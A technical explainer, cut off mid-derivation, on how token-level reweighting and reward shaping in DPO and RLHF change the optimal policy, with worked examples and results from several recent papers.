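# When token reweighting in preference optimization changes what behaviour is optimal

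## How preference training scores a response token by token

Preference optimization trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response might be "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and the rejected one "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method for training on such pairs, counts every word of a response equally. Many later methods give extra weight to the words that differ between the responses, here "Canberra" and "Sydney", because the preference presumably depends on them. If these two words count five times as much as the words around them, does training lead to the same behaviour faster, or does a different behaviour become optimal?

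Whether token reweighting changes what behaviour is optimal depends on how DPO's loss treats each token and on what "optimal" means. The literature uses the word in at least three ways.

### From comparisons to a loss

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is called a policy. Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned from example answers, and uses a frozen copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, to limit how far the policy moves from it.

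Learning from comparisons requires some assumption about how quality turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of zero between two responses gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a gap of about 2.2 gives the higher-reward response a 90 percent chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged.

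Maximizing reward alone would carry the policy into strange text on which nobody has checked the reward. The standard objective therefore charges a price for leaving the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes it. The older method for optimizing this objective, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy against it by trial and error.

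The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now let $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and define

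$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With these definitions, the quantity to minimize equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The KL-regularized optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, in which each of the reference model's probabilities is multiplied by an exponential of the reward. The reward dominates when β is small, and increasing β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

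The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids the sum by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

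$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big).$$

Each of the two terms is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference inside the brackets is the margin.

The KL-regularized optimum may not favour the response that people prefer. Suppose people choose Canberra over Sydney 90 percent of the time, β is 1, and the reference model is twenty times as likely to write Sydney. The optimum multiplies the odds of Canberra by nine, which still leaves them at 9 to 20, or 31 percent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, and conclude that DPO matches RLHF only if the reference model is good enough that the optimum favours the chosen response. Their arithmetic is right, but their conclusion seems too strong, because the derivation above uses only the identity between reward gaps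 and log-ratios, which holds whichever response is more likely under the optimum. Their result does show that "optimal" here means the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model, which can be a poor policy if the reference model is poor.

### A weight on every token

The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Write $\ell_t(y)$ for the log-ratio of the $t$-th token,

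$$\ell_t(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before that token. DPO's margin is then $\beta\sum_t \ell_t(y_w) - \beta\sum_t \ell_t(y_l)$, in which every token's log-ratio has a coefficient of 1. The general token-weighted loss replaces those ones with weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_t w_t(y_w)\,\ell_t(y_w) \;-\; \beta\sum_t w_t(y_l)\,\ell_t(y_l)\right).$$

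If each word and the full stop count as one token each, the first five tokens in the Australian pair are the same in both responses and follow the same text. Their log-ratios are therefore equal and cancel in the margin, provided each token has the same weight in both responses. The margin then depends only on the city and the full stop. The full stop can have a different probability in each response because it follows "Canberra" in one and "Sydney" in the other.

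*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) normalizes the weights in its general loss so that they sum to the number of tokens in the response, as they do in ordinary DPO. Raising one token's weight therefore requires lowering others. If the city name in a seven-token response is to count five times as much as each other token, it gets a weight of about 3.2 and the others get about 0.64 each.

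Standard DPO weights every token equally, but the log-ratios can still vary from token to token, and training can concentrate them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues), which covers work up to September 2025, describes standard DPO as comparing whole responses, so that one mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against the entire output. This describes the preference label, which applies to the whole response, rather than the token scores. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) examines the implicit rewards of individual tokens in a DPO-trained model of 2.8 billion parameters. It compares a correct summary of a post about a job offer with a version containing two errors, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a "management" position instead of an entry-level one. The rewards changed mainly at the errors and little elsewhere. This was a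 qualitative check on a few examples with a small model, so it is weak evidence of how reliably this happens. Still, a method that adds weight to the differing words may be adding it where the log-ratios already contribute most to the score.

The same paper rederives DPO by treating each token as a separate decision. At the optimum, a token's scaled log-ratio equals the token's reward plus a difference between two values of one function, a form known as potential-based shaping. When all weights equal 1, summing these differences over a response leaves a term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses just as $\log Z(x)$ did.

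A weight affects training in two places, which the gradient makes visible. If the weights are constants, and $m$ is the weighted margin, then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_w = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t w_t(y_w)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t w_t(y_l)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\right].$$

Inside the brackets, a larger weight increases its token's contribution to the gradient. But the weight also appears in the margin $m$, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows. A smaller change in a heavily weighted token's probability produces the same increase in the margin, so the gradient shrinks sooner. Because of this second effect, a weight acts only partly as a local learning rate.

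### Three meanings of "optimal"

**The population optimum.** With unlimited comparisons covering every pair of responses, and a policy that can represent any distribution, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference probabilities equal the true ones. For ordinary DPO, this means $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ must differ between any two responses by the same amount as the true reward, so the two functions can differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. That amount is fixed because probabilities must sum to one, and the resulting policy is exactly the KL-regularized optimum. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a closely related result for a squared loss that matches reward gaps directly. The theorem requires data that cover all prompts and pairs, and a reference model that gives every response nonzero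 probability.

For a weighted loss, the population optimum is a policy whose weighted score gaps equal the true reward gaps, if such a policy exists. The Australian pair is simple enough to solve by hand. Assuming the model always writes the other tokens, its only choice is between the two cities. If the reference model is evenly split, β is 1, and people prefer Canberra 90 percent of the time, ordinary DPO has its optimum at 90 percent Canberra. With a weight of five on the city, five times the log-ratio gap has to equal the same reward gap, so the odds of Canberra are the fifth root of nine, about 1.55 to 1, and the optimum falls to 61 percent. (Under the normalization of Huang and colleagues it would be 67 percent.) In this example, the extra weight moves the optimum toward an even split, exactly as a β five times larger would.

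The assumption of a fully flexible policy matters here, even with unlimited clean data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. The policy can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the probability of the first. The policy ends up favouring the second-best response, and its average reward is lower than before training. The frequency of each comparison therefore affects which policy is optimal when the policy is restricted, but not when the policy class can express the true reward.

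**The dataset minimizers.** Real data contain a few responses per prompt and often one label per pair. To see how much this leaves open, add a third answer, "The capital of Australia is Melbourne.", which appears in no comparison. The reference model gives Canberra 40 percent, Sydney 40 percent and Melbourne 20 percent. The data hold ten comparisons of Canberra with Sydney, nine of them won by Canberra, and β is again 1. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever Canberra is nine times as likely as Sydney. All of these policies qualify:

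| Policy | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| B | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| C | 9% | 1% | 90% |

The loss is the same for these policies because it depends only on differences between the log-probabilities of responses in the data. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, use the term likelihood underdetermination for the fact that adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both labelled responses leaves the loss unchanged. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknown probabilities, so the solutions form a line. Policy C is consistent with the theory because it is the KL-regularized optimum for a reward that scores Melbourne about 3 points above Canberra, and no comparison in the data contradicts that reward.

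*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a more extreme example, with one labelled pair and a third response to which the reference model assigns zero probability. DPO's loss reaches its minimum at a policy that gives that third response a probability of 0.9. RLHF cannot produce this policy because its optimum multiplies the reference probability, so the response's probability stays at zero. Xu and colleagues use this example to prove that the policies RLHF can reach are a proper subset of DPO's minimizers. However, the subset is proper only because of that zero probability. Language models ordinarily give every token some probability, and then a suitable reward exists for every DPO minimizer, as it did for policy C. RLHF's practical advantage must therefore come from something else, possibly that it applies the KL penalty to responses the policy itself generates,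 including ones outside the dataset, as Xu and colleagues also point out.

Guo and colleagues attribute the problem to how DPO estimates the part of its loss that pulls the policy toward the reference model. They separate this part of the population loss from the part that depends on the preferences. When the pull is computed over all responses, it vanishes only if the two models are equal, but DPO computes it from labelled pairs alone, which constrains only the gap between the two responses in each pair.

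When every pair has a single label and no response appears in two pairs, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimizes it. Fisch and colleagues show that a fully flexible policy can reach the lowest loss by driving every rejected response toward zero probability, as long as the chosen responses keep some probability, however small. They add that β can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot change the result. In the population setting, by contrast, β helps determine which policy is optimal. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that in actual training the margin can grow while the log-probabilities of both responses fall, which is called likelihood displacement.

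Gradient descent starts at the reference model and stops after a limited number of steps, so the policy it reaches may be far from minimizing the loss. In the earlier choice between two cities, with one comparison won by Canberra, we can train the log-odds of Canberra by gradient descent with very small steps. Solving the resulting equation gives the following probabilities of Canberra, where training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

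| Meaning of "optimal" | City weight 1 | City weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Population optimum, 90% true preference | 90% | 61% |
| Dataset minimizer, one labelled pair | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| Training endpoint at time 1 | 61% | 65% |
| Training endpoint at time 10 | 90% | 75% |
| Training endpoint at time 100 | 99% | 83% |

The weighted run is ahead at first because the weight makes its early updates larger, then falls behind as its margin saturates. A short run would therefore suggest that the weight speeds up learning, while a longer run would suggest that it holds the model back. The loss alone would suggest that both methods are heading to the same place. The numbers depend on plain gradient descent and would change with optimizers that rescale their steps.

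Much of DPO's practical success probably depends on factors other than its loss. In the original 2023 experiments on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues labelled the pairs with a sentiment classifier, and the more positive text always won. With such labels, fully minimizing the loss would make the margin between the preferred and rejected texts grow without limit. Yet DPO achieved higher reward than the other methods, including reinforcement learning with access to the true reward, at every distance from the reference model. The stopping point and the way the network generalized presumably helped limit the margins, which the loss did not.

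If some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents this standard result. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to DPO by treating the margin of each pair as a linear function of the change in parameters. Each pair then contributes one vector, the gradient of its margin, and the direction of the update converges to the maximum-margin solution for those vectors.

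Token weights change the vectors. Suppose one parameter controls the log-ratio gap at the city name and another controls the gap at the full stop. With equal weights, training on a single pair moves both parameters by the same amount. With a weight of five on the city name, the city parameter moves five times as far as the full-stop parameter. Both runs drive the loss toward zero, but they produce different policies. It is uncertain how far this carries over to a real model, because the linear approximation is accurate only near the reference model, while the theorem describes parameters that have grown without bound.

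## Spreading one reward over many tokens: when the optimum is provably unchanged

In the Australian example, a weight on the city name moved the population optimum. A related technique in RLHF has a proof that it leaves the optimum unchanged. An RLHF reward model scores only finished responses, so a policy that writes 150 tokens gets a single number at the end, and the training algorithm has to determine which tokens contributed to it. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Attention-Based Credit, which splits that number among the tokens. Each token's share is its attention weight, a measure of how much it contributes to the reward model's internal summary of the text. Chan and colleagues argue that any policy that is optimal for the split rewards is also optimal for the original one. Their proof relies on a 1999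 theorem about reinforcement learning.

### The reward-shaping theorem

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total reward. Many tasks use a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$.

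Extra rewards along the way can speed up learning, but the agent may start pursuing them instead of the goal. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites the example of a simulated cyclist that was supposed to ride to a goal but instead rode in a loop, collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

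$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The policies that are optimal with this addition are exactly those that are optimal without it. The proof is short when there is no discounting. From state $s_t$ to the final state $s_T$, the added rewards sum to

$$\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_{t+2})-\Phi(s_{t+1})\big) + \dots + \big(\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_t).$$

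Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_t)$ remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does next. All actions available in $s_t$ lose the same amount of value, so the best action doesn't change. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves $\gamma^{T-t}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_t)$, and in an endless task with a bounded potential the first term shrinks to zero. Without discounting, the added rewards around any closed path sum to zero, so the cyclist would gain nothing from a loop. Course slides from Brown University (2024) use the cyclist example to motivate the theorem.

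Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary, in the sense that for any added reward without it, there is some task in which the addition changes what is optimal. According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, this result assumes that one may choose the task's transitions freely. In a particular task, such an addition may still leave the optimum unchanged. For example, a stray bonus of 0.1 for a wrong action does not change the optimum if the right action is better by 3. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that every non-trivial environment has added rewards that preserve the optimum but lie outside the potential form they consider.

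Shaping that leaves the optimum unchanged can still help by giving the learner a head start. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates of the actions' values already include the potential. According to Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, the best potential equals the highest total reward attainable from each state. Optimal actions then earn an expected shaped reward of zero and all others earn less, so a mistake shows up immediately.

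The guarantee is easy to lose when the potential also depends on the action. Dynamic potential-based advice learns such a potential during training from an adviser's rewards for particular actions. Behboudian and colleagues show that this method lowers each action's value by that action's current potential. Since the amount differs between actions, the action with the highest shaped value may not be optimal. In their test on a two-by-two grid, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal, the agent failed to learn the optimal route even with more exploration. Adding the potential back when choosing actions restored the optimum, but good advice then slowed learning. Their solution leaves the reward unchanged, biases the agent's choices toward the advice, and reduces that bias to zero during training.

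### The same argument with a KL penalty

The KL-regularized optimum is a whole distribution over responses, which the 1999 theorem does not cover. But the cancellation still works. Let $s'$ be the text $s$ with token $a$ appended, let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for that token, and leave out discounting. Define the soft value of a partial text by working backward from the end of the response, where it is zero:

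$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+V(s')}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the best achievable reward minus penalty from $s$ onward. The KL-regularized optimum chooses each token with probability

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

If we add $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to every token's reward, with $\Phi$ equal to zero on finished responses, the recursion gives a new soft value of $V(s)-\Phi(s)$. In the exponent, the $\Phi(s')$ added to the reward cancels the one subtracted from $V(s')$, and the two $\Phi(s)$ terms cancel, so every token keeps its probability. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) use a version of this recursion without a reference model to show that a fine-tuned model's token log-probabilities are a shaped reward, with the soft value as the potential.

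For text there is a sharper test, which covers any change to the token rewards, whether or not it comes from a potential: **the KL-regularized optimum stays the same if and only if every response to a given prompt has its total reward changed by the same amount.** To prove it, let $G(x,y)$ be the total reward of a response before the change and $G'(x,y)$ the total after it. The objective depends on the token rewards only through these totals, so the optimum is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(G/\beta)/Z$ before and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(G'/\beta)/Z'$ after. The two are equal exactly when

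$$\exp\!\left(\frac{G'(x,y)-G(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = \frac{Z'(x)}{Z(x)}$$

for every response that the reference model can produce. The right-hand side depends only on the prompt, so the change in total reward must too. Conversely, adding the same amount to every total multiplies the numerator and the normalizing sum by the same factor, which cancels.

A potential changes the total by $\Phi(x,y)-\Phi(x)$, its value on the finished response minus its value on the bare prompt. The test therefore requires $\Phi$ to have the same value on every finished response to the prompt. That value is usually zero, which Behboudian and colleagues mention in a footnote as a way to remove the leftover term in tasks that end. The requirement holds automatically in a task with a single end state, but in text generation every finished response is a different end state, so $\Phi$ can differ between them.

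In text, whether an added reward preserves the optimum depends almost entirely on this end condition. Text only grows, so there is exactly one way to reach any partial text. If an added reward depends only on the text so far, we can write it as a difference of potentials by defining $\Phi$ of a partial text as the sum of the additions up to that point. For example, a bonus of 5 for writing "Sydney" has this form, with a $\Phi$ that jumps by 5 when the word appears. The bonus changes the optimum because $\Phi$ is still 5 higher when the response ends. To meet the end condition, later tokens would have to subtract 5. Writing a text reward as a difference of potentials is therefore not enough to prove that the optimum is unchanged, and one also has to check the value of $\Phi$ at the end of the response.

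### Checking Attention-Based Credit

Chan and colleagues weight each generated token $t$ by $a_t$, the reward model's attention weight on that token when it scores the finished response, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. In the version their proof covers, each token receives $a_t\,r(x,y)$ and the last token also receives the original reward $r(x,y)$, so the total is $2r(x,y)$. They also introduce a mixture in which each token receives $\kappa\,a_t\,r(x,y)$ and the last token receives an additional $(1-\kappa)\,r(x,y)$, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 (they call it $\beta$). The total is then $r(x,y)$, the same as before the split.

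Their proof uses a potential equal to the final reward times the sum of the attention weights so far. Both factors depend on the finished response, so this potential is not a function of the partial text alone. Suppose the reward model gives the Canberra response a reward of 3 and the Sydney response a reward of 1, and in both cases puts 8 percent of its attention on each of the five opening tokens, 50 percent on the city and 10 percent on the full stop. Splitting the reward by attention gives "The" 0.24 if the response goes on to name Canberra and 0.08 if it goes on to name Sydney. A potential that depended only on the text so far would give "The" the same reward in both cases. Attention shares therefore violate the general condition that Forbes and colleagues state for the conversion methods they review, which is that a step's added reward must not depend on later actions.

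Chan and colleagues try to get around this by using the completion that the current policy would produce. Greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most likely token, does assign one completion to each partial text. But the potential then changes whenever the policy does, and the cancellation fails because a token that departs from the expected completion changes the final reward in only one half of the difference.

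The conclusion of Chan and colleagues' proposition still holds. Doubling every total doesn't change which response has the highest reward, so a policy that simply maximizes reward has the same optimum. With a KL penalty, doubling does change the optimum. The mixture passes the equal-change test because it leaves each response's total unchanged. This is true even at κ = 1, where none of the original final reward remains and Chan and colleagues warn that their proposition no longer applies. They kept the totals constant in their experiments, so their training objective had the right optimum.

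The training algorithm does not exactly optimize this objective. Chan and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time. PPO evaluates a token by the rewards from that token onward, on the assumption that a choice cannot affect rewards the model has already received. That assumption fails when attention determines each token's share of the reward, because choosing "Canberra" also raises the reward for the earlier token "The". In the example, the city and the full stop together earn 1.8 in the Canberra response and 0.6 in the Sydney response, so PPO would use a gap of 1.2 when the true gap is 2. With β equal to 1, it would end up multiplying the odds of Canberra by 3.3 instead of the correct 7.4.

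The order can even reverse. If the opening tokens had 80 percent of the attention in the Canberra response and 20 percent in the Sydney response, the remaining rewards would be 0.6 and 0.8, and PPO would favour Sydney. How much this matters in real training depends on how strongly attention to the early tokens varies with what follows. A potential that depends only on the text so far avoids the problem, because it changes the total reward from a given point onward by the same amount whichever token comes next.

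### What happened in training

Chan and colleagues compared attention shares with an even split over the tokens and with the usual single reward at the end. They report the average reward during training, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Task | Model | Attention shares | Even split | Single final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 7.21 ± 0.39 |
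| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.03 ± 0.13 |
| One-turn dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 5.78 ± 0.14 |

An average over all of training reflects both speed and the final result, so these numbers cannot separate the two. The film-review curves show them separately: runs with attention shares took fewer than half the steps to reach the best reward the single-reward runs achieved, and then ended higher. On the dialogue task, an automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model's responses to the single-reward model's 69 percent of the time. If the optimum is the same, a higher endpoint must come from better optimization, which is how Chan and colleagues explain it.

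Some of the benefit came from spreading the reward at all, rather than from picking out important tokens. When the film reviews had to be longer, at 140 to 160 tokens, training with a single final reward became unstable and often collapsed. Training stayed stable when the reward was split evenly across tokens, although an even split contains no information about which tokens matter.

Later results for Attention-Based Credit were worse. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, tested it against their own method, which runs the reward model on every partial response and gives each token the resulting change in score:

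$$\tilde r_t = r(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y_{<t}).$$

These rewards sum to $r(x,y)$ minus the score of the bare prompt. That score is the same for every response to a prompt, so RED passes the equal-change test. RED also suits PPO because each token's reward depends only on the text up to that token. Li and colleagues describe the partial-text score as the potential. Strictly, the potential has to drop to zero when the response ends, or adding its differences to the original reward would count the final score twice. Their formula avoids this because it replaces the original reward. An appendix also tries to derive DPO's loss from the token rewards, but it treats a normalizing sum that depends on the preceding text as if it depended only on the prompt. The equality of the optima does not rely on that step.

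On a question-answering dataset called Nectar, the average reward on test prompts was:

| Base model | Before reinforcement learning | PPO, single final reward | PPO, attention shares | PPO, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | −1.85 | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.51 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

If all the runs kept the response totals as intended, the three kinds of reward have the same KL-regularized optimum. Yet splitting the reward across tokens by attention left Llama 3 slightly worse than before training, so sharing an optimum evidently guarantees little about where a run ends up.

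Li and colleagues suspect that attention weights are a poor guide to which tokens deserve credit, but one of their own experiments makes that explanation less convincing. They added random noise to each token's reward and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token, so the total stayed the same. RED still beat a single final reward when the noise was as large as the spread of the token rewards. PPO seems to work despite inaccurate credit if the errors average out. Errors from attention shares may not average out, because they depend on what the model writes later, so the PPO problem described above may be a better explanation. Neither set of experiments tests that explanation directly.

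A more recent method fails the equal-change test. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trains a small network on 64 auxiliary tasks to produce a bonus $\Phi(x,y)$ for a prompt and a finished response, and adds 0.3 times this bonus to the reward. Chu writes the bonus as a sum of potential differences over the tokens and concludes that the optimal policy cannot change. In the proof, Chu notes that the sum depends only on the initial and final states, but then treats it as independent of the policy. The final state is the finished response, which depends on the policy. Without discounting, the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if it is the same for every response to a prompt, in which case it carries no information about which response is better.

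Chu's training objective pushes the other way, since one of its terms trains the bonus to help separate preferred responses from rejected ones. Another term penalizes bonuses that stray from the potential form, but in text any bonus on finished responses has that form, with a potential that is zero until the last token and then jumps. The bonus can change the optimum substantially, because Chu uses a β of 0.004, at which a difference of only 0.01 between two responses' bonuses roughly doubles the odds of one against the other. The bonus raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatically judged test of instruction-following, from 84.3 to 90.8 percent, and its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5 to 53.4 percent. These gains may well come from a better reward, which is a reasonable goal but a different one from reaching the old optimum faster.

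### Why multiplying is different from adding

Besides potentials, Ng and colleagues list one other harmless change, multiplying every reward by the same positive constant. Doubling all rewards, for example, doesn't change which of two responses has the higher reward, so the optimal policy stays the same if the only objective is to maximize reward.

With a KL penalty, the size of the gap matters as well as its sign. The KL-regularized optimum depends on the reward only through $r(x,y)/\beta$, so multiplying the rewards by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. In the earlier choice between two cities, the optimum was 90 percent Canberra, or odds of 9 to 1. Doubling the rewards, as the first version of Attention-Based Credit does, squares the odds to 81 to 1 and moves the optimum to 99 percent. Halving them moves it to 75 percent. Multiplying by $c$ also fails the equal-change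 test unless all responses had the same reward to begin with, because it changes each response's total by $(c-1)\,r(x,y)$.

Multiplying the rewards by a constant leaves the optimum unchanged if β adjusts to keep the KL divergence at a fixed target, because doubling the rewards then doubles β. Chan and colleagues used an adaptive penalty of this kind. DPO makes no such adjustment, because β is fixed in its loss. A token weight in DPO also scales a log-ratio that differs between responses, and nothing later in the response cancels the difference. A weight of five on the city name therefore moved the optimum from 90 to 61 percent, whereas a potential with a constant end value would have left it unchanged.

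## Weighting tokens by attention: the exact optimum of a token-weighted objective

Ordinary DPO is derived from an objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and Huang and colleagues try to justify weighted DPO in the same way. They derive the loss of their token-weighted DPO (TwDPO), from May 2026, from an objective whose KL penalty uses the same token weights. They expect an exact solution to require "complex token-level dynamic programming", so they use an approximate solution and bound its error.

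If each token's weight depends only on the prompt and the preceding text, a few lines of dynamic programming are enough to prove that the loss and the weighted objective have exactly the same optimum, which usually differs from that of ordinary DPO. This result doesn't cover the weights in Huang and colleagues' experiments, because those depend on more than the preceding text.

### A judge's attention as the weight

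TwDPO's loss is the general token-weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_w$ with weights $w_t = |y|\,a_t$, where $|y|$ is the response's length and the shares $a_t$ of its tokens sum to 1. A variant without the length factor did worse on two of the three benchmarks. The objective that Huang and colleagues start from is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\sum_t w_t\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

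AttentionPO is the version of TwDPO tested in the paper. Before training, it shows the reference model a prompt with both responses, without the preference label, and asks for a one-letter verdict on which response is better. It then takes the last layer's attention weights from the verdict to every response token, averaged over that layer's heads. It repeats this with the order of the responses swapped, averages the two passes, and rescales the weights in each response to sum to 1. Language models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token whatever it is, so AttentionPO resets that token's weight to $1/|y|$ and rescales the rest. The procedure requires two extra forward passes per pair.

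The weights are very uneven. One of the two main starting models is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned only on example answers. In its training data, the chosen responses average 269 tokens, and the largest share in a response averages 0.124. A token with that share in a response of that length has a weight of 0.124 × 269, or about 33. The standard deviation of the shares within a response is 0.018, so at that length the weights have a standard deviation of nearly 5 and a mean of 1. A few tokens therefore have very large weights, and most presumably have weights below 1. The common tokens with the highest average shares include "True", "False", "Yes", "No" and "Neutral". For the other starting model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3, stems of negations such as "doesn" and "wouldn" also rank high.

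### Solving the objective from the last token backward

Let $s$ be a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the text so far, and suppose the next token's weight is a positive number $w(s)$ that depends only on this prefix. We can then work backward from the end of the response. On a finished response, set the value $V$ equal to the reward $r(x,y)$. (The earlier recursion had a value of zero there because it counted rewards token by token. Here the whole reward arrives at the end.)

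At an earlier prefix, let $Q(s,a) = V(s')$, where $s'$ is $s$ with token $a$ appended. If the policy is optimal from $s'$ onward, the expected reward minus penalty from $s$ onward is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - \beta w(s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

This is the ordinary KL-regularized objective for a single choice, with $\beta w(s)$ in place of β, so it has the usual solution:

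$$V(s) = \beta w(s)\,\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta w(s)}\right),$$

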